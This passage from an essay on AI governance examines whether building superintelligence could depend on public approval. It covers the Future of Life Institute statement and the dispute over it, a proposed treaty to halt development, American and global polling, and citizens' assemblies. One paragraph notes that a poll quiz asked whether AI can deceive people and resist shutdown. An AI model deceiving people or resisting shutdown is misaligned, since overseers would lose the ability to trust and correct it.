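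Designers could give the same yes-or-no vote to people who had no part in the project, for example by extrapolating ten regions of the world separately. But extra vetoes make mistaken refusals more likely. If each region had an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly rejecting an acceptable plan, the chance that at least one would do so is 40 percent. Requiring only eight of the ten regions to approve would cut the chance of a mistaken refusal to about 1 percent, but superintelligence could then go ahead against the wishes of everyone in the other two.

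## What people approve of now, and how it could be measured

An AI that nobody has built would have to produce the extrapolated verdicts from ten regions, but pollsters can already ask people what they think today. The best-known campaign to make superintelligence depend on public approval has used a poll to support its case.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that would end only when two conditions were met. Scientists would have to agree broadly that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and the project would need "strong public buy-in". Early signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, five Nobel laureates, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's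 national security adviser.

Because both conditions must hold, neither a favourable poll nor scientific agreement about safety could end the prohibition on its own. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed, said that this was not a ban "in the usual sense" and only required adequate safety measures. That is a fair description of the first condition, but the second also requires public support, whereas a company that proves a new drug safe doesn't have to show that the public wants it on the market.

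The statement doesn't define "strong public buy-in". The public could be the citizens of the country where a company is based, or everyone superintelligence could kill. "Strong" could mean 60 percent or 95 percent. The statement also doesn't specify whether a poll, a referendum or a vote in parliament would measure support, or how long it would have to last. Suppose that in 2035, 70 percent of Americans and 45 percent of people worldwide favour building. An American company could cite the American figure as strong public buy-in, while its opponents could cite the worldwide figure to argue that it lacked even a majority.

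### The dispute over the statement

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, called the statement counterproductive and thought that any concrete version of the policy "would not feel nice to sign". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who signed the statement, reports Ball's objections and defends it in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. He understands Ball to be arguing that stopping everyone from building superintelligence would take a global organisation with almost unchecked power, and that this would be worse than letting development continue.

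Ball added that he would have kept quiet if the signatories had simply opposed ever building superintelligence. He was worried by the demand that safety be proven first, because he couldn't see how existing research could continue under it. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, who had assumed the clause was there to win over people like Ball. But Ball has a point, because if scientists can learn to control very capable systems only by experimenting on them, a prohibition that stops the experiments could also stop anyone from meeting the condition for lifting it.

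Mowshowitz replies that the statement doesn't commit anyone to a particular policy. Its purpose is to create common knowledge, so that people who oppose a rush to superintelligence learn how many others do too, and that those others also know this. He reads it as ruling out only actions with a substantial chance of directly bringing about superintelligence under anything like present conditions. Since the loudest critics thought superintelligence was years away, he argues that a reasonable version of the rule would barely affect AI development in the meantime. This argument gets weaker as companies get closer to superintelligence.

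Max Tegmark, the institute's president, compared the statement to early demands for a ban on child labour, which campaigners made before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that child labour laws are much easier to put into practice. Tegmark is right that people can call for a goal before working out the details, but "public buy-in" is part of the rule for ending the prohibition, so governments would need to define what counts as buy-in.

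One of Mowshowitz's readers asked whether any technology, from fire to mobile phones, had ever met both conditions. Probably very few did before they spread. People came to accept cars and television largely by living with them, and could still restrict them afterwards. The statement requires approval before anyone has lived with the technology, which is a stricter test than earlier technologies faced. The justification is that after a mistake with superintelligence, nobody might be able to restrict it.

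### Attempts to turn it into law

The most detailed plan for such a prohibition comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would forbid anyone to train an AI with more than 10²⁴ computing operations. That is a little less than developers used for several well-known models of 2025. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than 16 top-end AI chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.

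Scher and colleagues admit that their proposed halt would give up some benefits of AI, end the American lead and create some openings for authoritarian rule, but they think the alternative is worse. The halt could last for decades, until developers could build superintelligence safely. An executive council would govern the agreement. Its first members would be the United States and China, since a small council can respond quickly. The public would therefore have a say mainly through two governments, only one of which faces competitive elections.

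In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Bannon called for stronger oversight of AI at an event called the Pro-Human Assembly, and Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause on advanced AI the next day (Stan, 2026, *Hit the brakes*). President Trump rejected calls for a slowdown that month, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, the campaigner Andrea Miotti (2026) urged governments not to wait for another warning.

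### The poll that came with the statement

The institute supported its statement with a survey of 2,000 American adults. The firm Bryson Gillette conducted it between September 29 and October 5, 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. In its summary, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), the institute reports that 64 percent thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or ever, and that 5 percent supported the status quo of fast, unregulated development.

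The full results, in *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), show that the 64 percent combines two views. Thirty percent of the sample wanted nobody ever to develop superhuman AI, and the other 34 percent would allow it once it was safe. If developers proved it safe and persuaded everyone except the 30 percent, support would reach 70 percent, which is above a two-thirds threshold but far below 95 percent.

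The 5 percent figure covers only people who wanted developers to build superhuman AI as quickly as possible. Another 11 percent or so wanted development to go through normal business processes, which many people would also call the status quo. Tegmark said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", but his 95 percent includes the 11 percent and everyone who was unsure or gave an ambiguous answer.

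Before answering, respondents read that superhuman AI would far exceed the best humans at almost all mental tasks, and that many researchers thought it might follow within months or weeks of AI that matched human experts. The short description also mentioned "enormous benefits" and "extreme risks". This is more information than most polls give, though much less than a person would get from months of study.

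The pollsters also asked people what AI could already do, and grouped them by how many of 16 questions they got right:

| Knowledge of current AI | Against superhuman AI, or only once it is safe | For developing it normally or as fast as possible |
|---|---|---|
| High | 72 percent | 13 percent |
| Moderate | 64 percent | 15 percent |
| Low | 49 percent | 23 percent |

The survey compares different people at one moment, so it can't show whether learning more would make anyone more cautious. The quiz asked whether AI could deceive people and resist being shut down, so people who had already heard about these dangers scored higher. People who described their own knowledge as advanced or expert were less cautious. Forty-six percent of them supported unrestricted development, as did 52 percent of people who worked in AI.

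### Speed, fear and refusal

Independent pollsters have since asked similar questions, although few have asked about superintelligence itself. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from 2026 in which 55 to 77 percent of Americans thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down. In one of them, AP-NORC polled 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28 and found that 64 percent thought AI technology in the United States was developing too fast, 27 percent thought the pace was about right and 8 percent thought it was not fast enough.

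That is the same 64 percent as in the institute's poll, but the two answers mean different things. Someone who thinks AI is developing too fast may still look forward to superintelligence in 2045. Saying "too fast" is some evidence that they would rather build it later than now, but no evidence about whether they want it built at all.

Two polls that offered people the option of stopping got very different results:

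| | Quinnipiac University | CBS News/YouGov |
|---|---|---|
| Dates in 2026 | September 24–27 | September 16–18 |
| Sample | 1,202 adults | 2,051 adults |
| Stop | 30 percent | 12 percent |
| Slow down | 47 percent | 43 percent |
| Keep the current pace | 14 percent | 37 percent |
| Speed up | 5 percent | 7 percent |

The 18-point difference in support for stopping is much larger than the margins of error (3.5 and 2.5 points). The wording probably explains a lot of it. Quinnipiac asked whether companies should stop or slow down developing "powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated". CBS asked only about the speed of AI research and development, without mentioning safety or when a stop would end. People may find it easier to support stopping when they know why it is happening and when it would end.

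Fearing AI is different from wanting to slow its development. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a September 2026 poll in which 53 percent of Democrats, 45 percent of independents and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

A frightened person can still accept a risk, as Ines did. In the institute's survey, 66 percent thought possible human extinction was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, and 58 percent thought an end to disease, ageing and death was a good reason to develop it, so at least 24 percent agreed with both. To apply a test of acceptance, a pollster would need to ask these people how large a risk of extinction they would tolerate for those benefits.

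Many polls aren't about whether to build advanced AI. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*, Roser (2026) compared five recent surveys and found more negative than positive views of AI in every one, but also that wording mattered. When a survey offers a middle answer, many people choose it. Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 adults in June whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more excited or more concerned. Fifty-two percent were more concerned, 9 percent more excited, and 37 percent equally both. Respondents might have been thinking of homework or customer service, so the result is poor evidence of their views on superintelligence.

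The Pew Research Center's results over time are more useful because they show how quickly opinion can move. The share who were more concerned rose from 38 percent in 2022 to 52 percent in 2023, and has stayed between 50 and 52 percent since. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and its use spread widely over the next year. If opinion can shift that much in a year, a government that wants lasting support would need to measure it more than once.

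### A future that many people do not want

Most of these questions are about how fast AI should develop or how dangerous it is. But the polling firm Blue Rose Research asked just over 2,000 Americans about futures in which AI companies get what they hope for. The writer Ruxandra Teslo published the results on November 28 in *Building an unpopular world* (2026). Sixty-five percent opposed a world without work, and 20 percent welcomed it. Sixty-eight percent wanted humans to make all major decisions, and 59 percent rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI.

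Teslo concludes that Americans are rejecting "AI gone right". This matters for Bostrom's argument, which usually assumes that life after a successful launch would be at least as good as life now. Suppose someone discounts the future at 3 percent a year, so that the 1,400 years they could expect after a successful launch are worth about 33, and the 40 they could expect without one are worth about 18. If they think a year after the launch would be only half as good as a year now, the 33 falls to about 16. Even a guaranteed success would then leave them worse off, so they would have no reason to accept any risk.

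These answers may change. People who picture a world without work may imagine being poor, or may underestimate how much they would enjoy their free time. People can also want superintelligence without wanting it to run the world, so the 59 percent may partly be objecting to a particular alignment target.

Two other results bear more directly on the decision to build. Forty-five percent wanted no superintelligent AI agents to exist, and 58 percent would press a button to stop AI from advancing. Unlike a real ban, the button would stop every country at once, at no cost, and without the powerful global organisation that Ball fears, so some people who would press it might oppose a ban. If the 45 percent kept their view, at most 55 percent of Americans could approve of building superintelligent agents.

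### Opinion outside the United States

Americans make up about 4 percent of the world's population and are unusually pessimistic about AI. Ipsos's *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*, which draws on a survey of 32 countries, reports that 35 percent of Americans think AI's impact on society is negative, 10 percent think it is positive, and most think it is mixed. Ipsos's global results show that people in Asia and Latin America are more excited about AI, while people in Europe and North America are more nervous.

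Gallup found more positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of 37 countries (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). People in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to be more afraid of the future, which Gallup called the "Paradox of the Worried West" (Gault, 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*). This is further evidence against treating heavy use as consent.

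Whether buy-in exists could therefore depend on which public is counted. The 30 percent of Americans who want nobody ever to develop superhuman AI are a little over 1 percent of humanity. Their votes would keep approval below 95 percent in the United States, but not worldwide unless enough other people also voted no. Still, feeling positive about AI is very different from accepting a risk of extinction. A farmer in Kenya may like an app that identifies crop diseases and have no opinion about superintelligence.

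### How to measure informed opinion

Frazier (2026) notes in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* that polls can give only a broad idea of what the public might support. A deliberative poll is meant to show what people would think if they knew more. Organisers survey a random sample, give its members balanced briefing materials, and bring them together in small moderated groups. The groups question experts who disagree, and then everyone answers the original questions again.

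A second random sample, the comparison group, answers both surveys without deliberating. Suppose support for building rises from 35 to 50 percent among the people who deliberated, and from 35 to 40 percent in the comparison group because of a medical breakthrough in the news. Deliberation then accounts for about 10 of the 15 points. The organisers should also report how many people moved in each direction, since a rise of 10 points could mean that 10 percent became supporters and nobody became an opponent, or that 30 percent became supporters and 20 percent became opponents.

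A citizens' assembly is usually smaller and lasts longer, and its members write joint recommendations. Organisers typically send out random invitations and then choose among the volunteers so that the assembly matches the population in age, sex, region and education. An assembly chosen this way may still misrepresent the population's views on AI. If the population is evenly split between enthusiasts and sceptics, but 10 percent of enthusiasts and only 5 percent of sceptics accept the invitation, two-thirds of the volunteers will be enthusiasts. Organisers can correct for this by asking volunteers about AI beforehand and balancing the assembly by their answers as well.

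Governments and others have often used such methods. The Yale political scientist Hélène Landemore (2023) cited a count of close to 600 examples by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. AI companies have tried them too. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore describes three cases at Meta. In 2022 the company held online discussions about harassment in virtual reality with nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries, and in 2023 and 2024 it held two forums on generative AI with more than 1,000 people each.

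Those two forums covered questions such as whether chatbots should be open with users and how long companies should keep data. The results would be weak evidence about people's views on superintelligence, however much the participants changed their minds, because nobody asked them to weigh cures against a risk of extinction. The panel of 100 that Greenblatt suggested to Barnett would consider almost exactly the right question, but it was only a thought experiment.

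DemocracyNext, in *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance*, objects that the companies running these exercises set the agenda, treat the results as advice, and sometimes leave out people who know nothing about AI. Leaving these people out could bias the verdict for or against building advanced AI. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, people with low quiz scores were more favourable to superhuman AI than average, but people who said they knew little about AI were more common among its opponents.

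*What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* recommends letting assemblies judge what a society values and how much risk it should accept, and later review whether institutions acted legitimately. It says specialists should diagnose technical failures, because that work is urgent and needs expertise, and officials should handle emergencies within limits that an assembly set beforehand. This division of labour would also suit Greenblatt's panel, whose members could set a limit on risk and leave the estimates to experts.

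### A world assembly to set the pace

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (September 2026), Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first minister of digital affairs, proposed giving an assembly a role in slowing AI down. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI had both just said that companies should pace the development of frontier AI. Landemore and Tang think the executives can't simply agree to slow down, because each company fears its rivals and the American and Chinese governments fear each other.

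They compare the situation to a stag hunt, a parable from Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but any hunter can leave to catch a hare alone. Everyone prefers a share of the stag, so a hunter leaves only if he doubts the others will stay. Similarly, they argue, each company and country would do better from a shared slowdown than from a temporary lead, provided it trusted the others to slow down too.

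Suppose a shared slowdown is worth 10 to a company, racing ahead is worth 6 whatever the others do, and slowing down while someone else races is worth 0. If *p* is the probability that all the others will slow down, the company should slow down when 10*p* is more than 6, which means *p* is above 60 percent. With nine rivals whose decisions are independent, the company would need to be more than 94 percent sure that each one will slow down.

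Landemore and Tang therefore want a way for the parties to reassure one another. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised independent evaluators access to their systems, but the companies engage those evaluators and define the risk limits themselves, so a rival government has little reason to trust the results. Landemore and Tang propose a citizens' assembly as a witness that everyone can believe. It would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both the companies and national governments.

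The reassurance works only if the parties prefer a shared slowdown to winning. If a government thinks that winning is worth 12 rather than 6, it will race even when it is certain that everyone else will slow down. Trump may see it that way, given his remark that "whoever wins AI, wins." An assembly could still influence such a government if the country's voters took the verdict seriously, but through political pressure rather than reassurance.

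Briefing the members would be difficult too. Experts disagree about the risk by a factor of ten or more, and whoever chose the speakers could bias the result. The members would speak dozens of languages, and AI translation or moderation could introduce further bias. Landemore cites an investigation by *The Economist*, which found that 25 leading AI models often expressed more extreme values than average respondents in 88 countries and tended to make the world's moral views look more alike than they are. Organisers could have people check the models' summaries, but this would take time.

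An assembly of 1,000 people with seats allocated by population would have about 170 members from China and 40 from the United States. That is fair to individuals, but the American government might refuse to let an assembly that is 4 percent American limit American companies. Members from authoritarian countries might also be afraid to contradict their governments. Secret ballots would help, but wouldn't protect members who spoke up in discussions.

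The assembly would also need some authority. Democracy Without Borders reports that Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas once suggested adding a worldwide citizens' assembly to OpenAI's board, or replacing the board's appointed members with one. That would give the assembly power over only one company. In her other essay, Landemore proposes a global constitution for AI. Hundreds of millions of people would help write it by answering questions from chatbots, and slower assemblies would later revise it. She compares its force to that of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. No court can enforce the Declaration and many signatories break it, though they can lose their reputation by doing so. A government that ignored a verdict on superintelligence might not face even that penalty, because there might be no survivors to judge it.

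### Safeguards instead of approval

Altman and Brockman proposed limits on superintelligence on November 30, 2026. Developers could pass each limit only after showing that they had adequate safeguards. Scher and colleagues' agreement likewise ends when development is safe, and the first condition in the *Statement on Superintelligence* is also a safety requirement.

A condition about safeguards has practical advantages because engineers can test a protection against known attacks, and the result doesn't depend on how a pollster words a question, which country's citizens vote, or whether there has been a scare in the news. But it wouldn't satisfy people who object to superintelligence for reasons other than safety. Anyone who dreads a world without work would still have the same reason to oppose a system, even if developers proved it would stay under human control.

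Public approval without safeguards could be just as inadequate. Most people in a country might favour building the system because they had heard about the cures but not the dangers, and their approval would not make it safer. Requiring both conditions, as the statement does, protects against both mistakes, but it also gives two groups the power to delay the cures.

Experts alone cannot decide when safeguards are adequate, because somebody has to choose how much remaining risk is acceptable. Altman has said that "the world should accept some bad things happening for the benefits" of AI. Austin (2026) quotes this remark in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* and objects that nobody elected Altman to make that choice. If OpenAI sets the acceptable risk, its limits will reflect how much danger OpenAI is willing to impose on other people. A citizens' assembly could set the limit instead, and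 OpenAI would then have to show that its safeguards met it.
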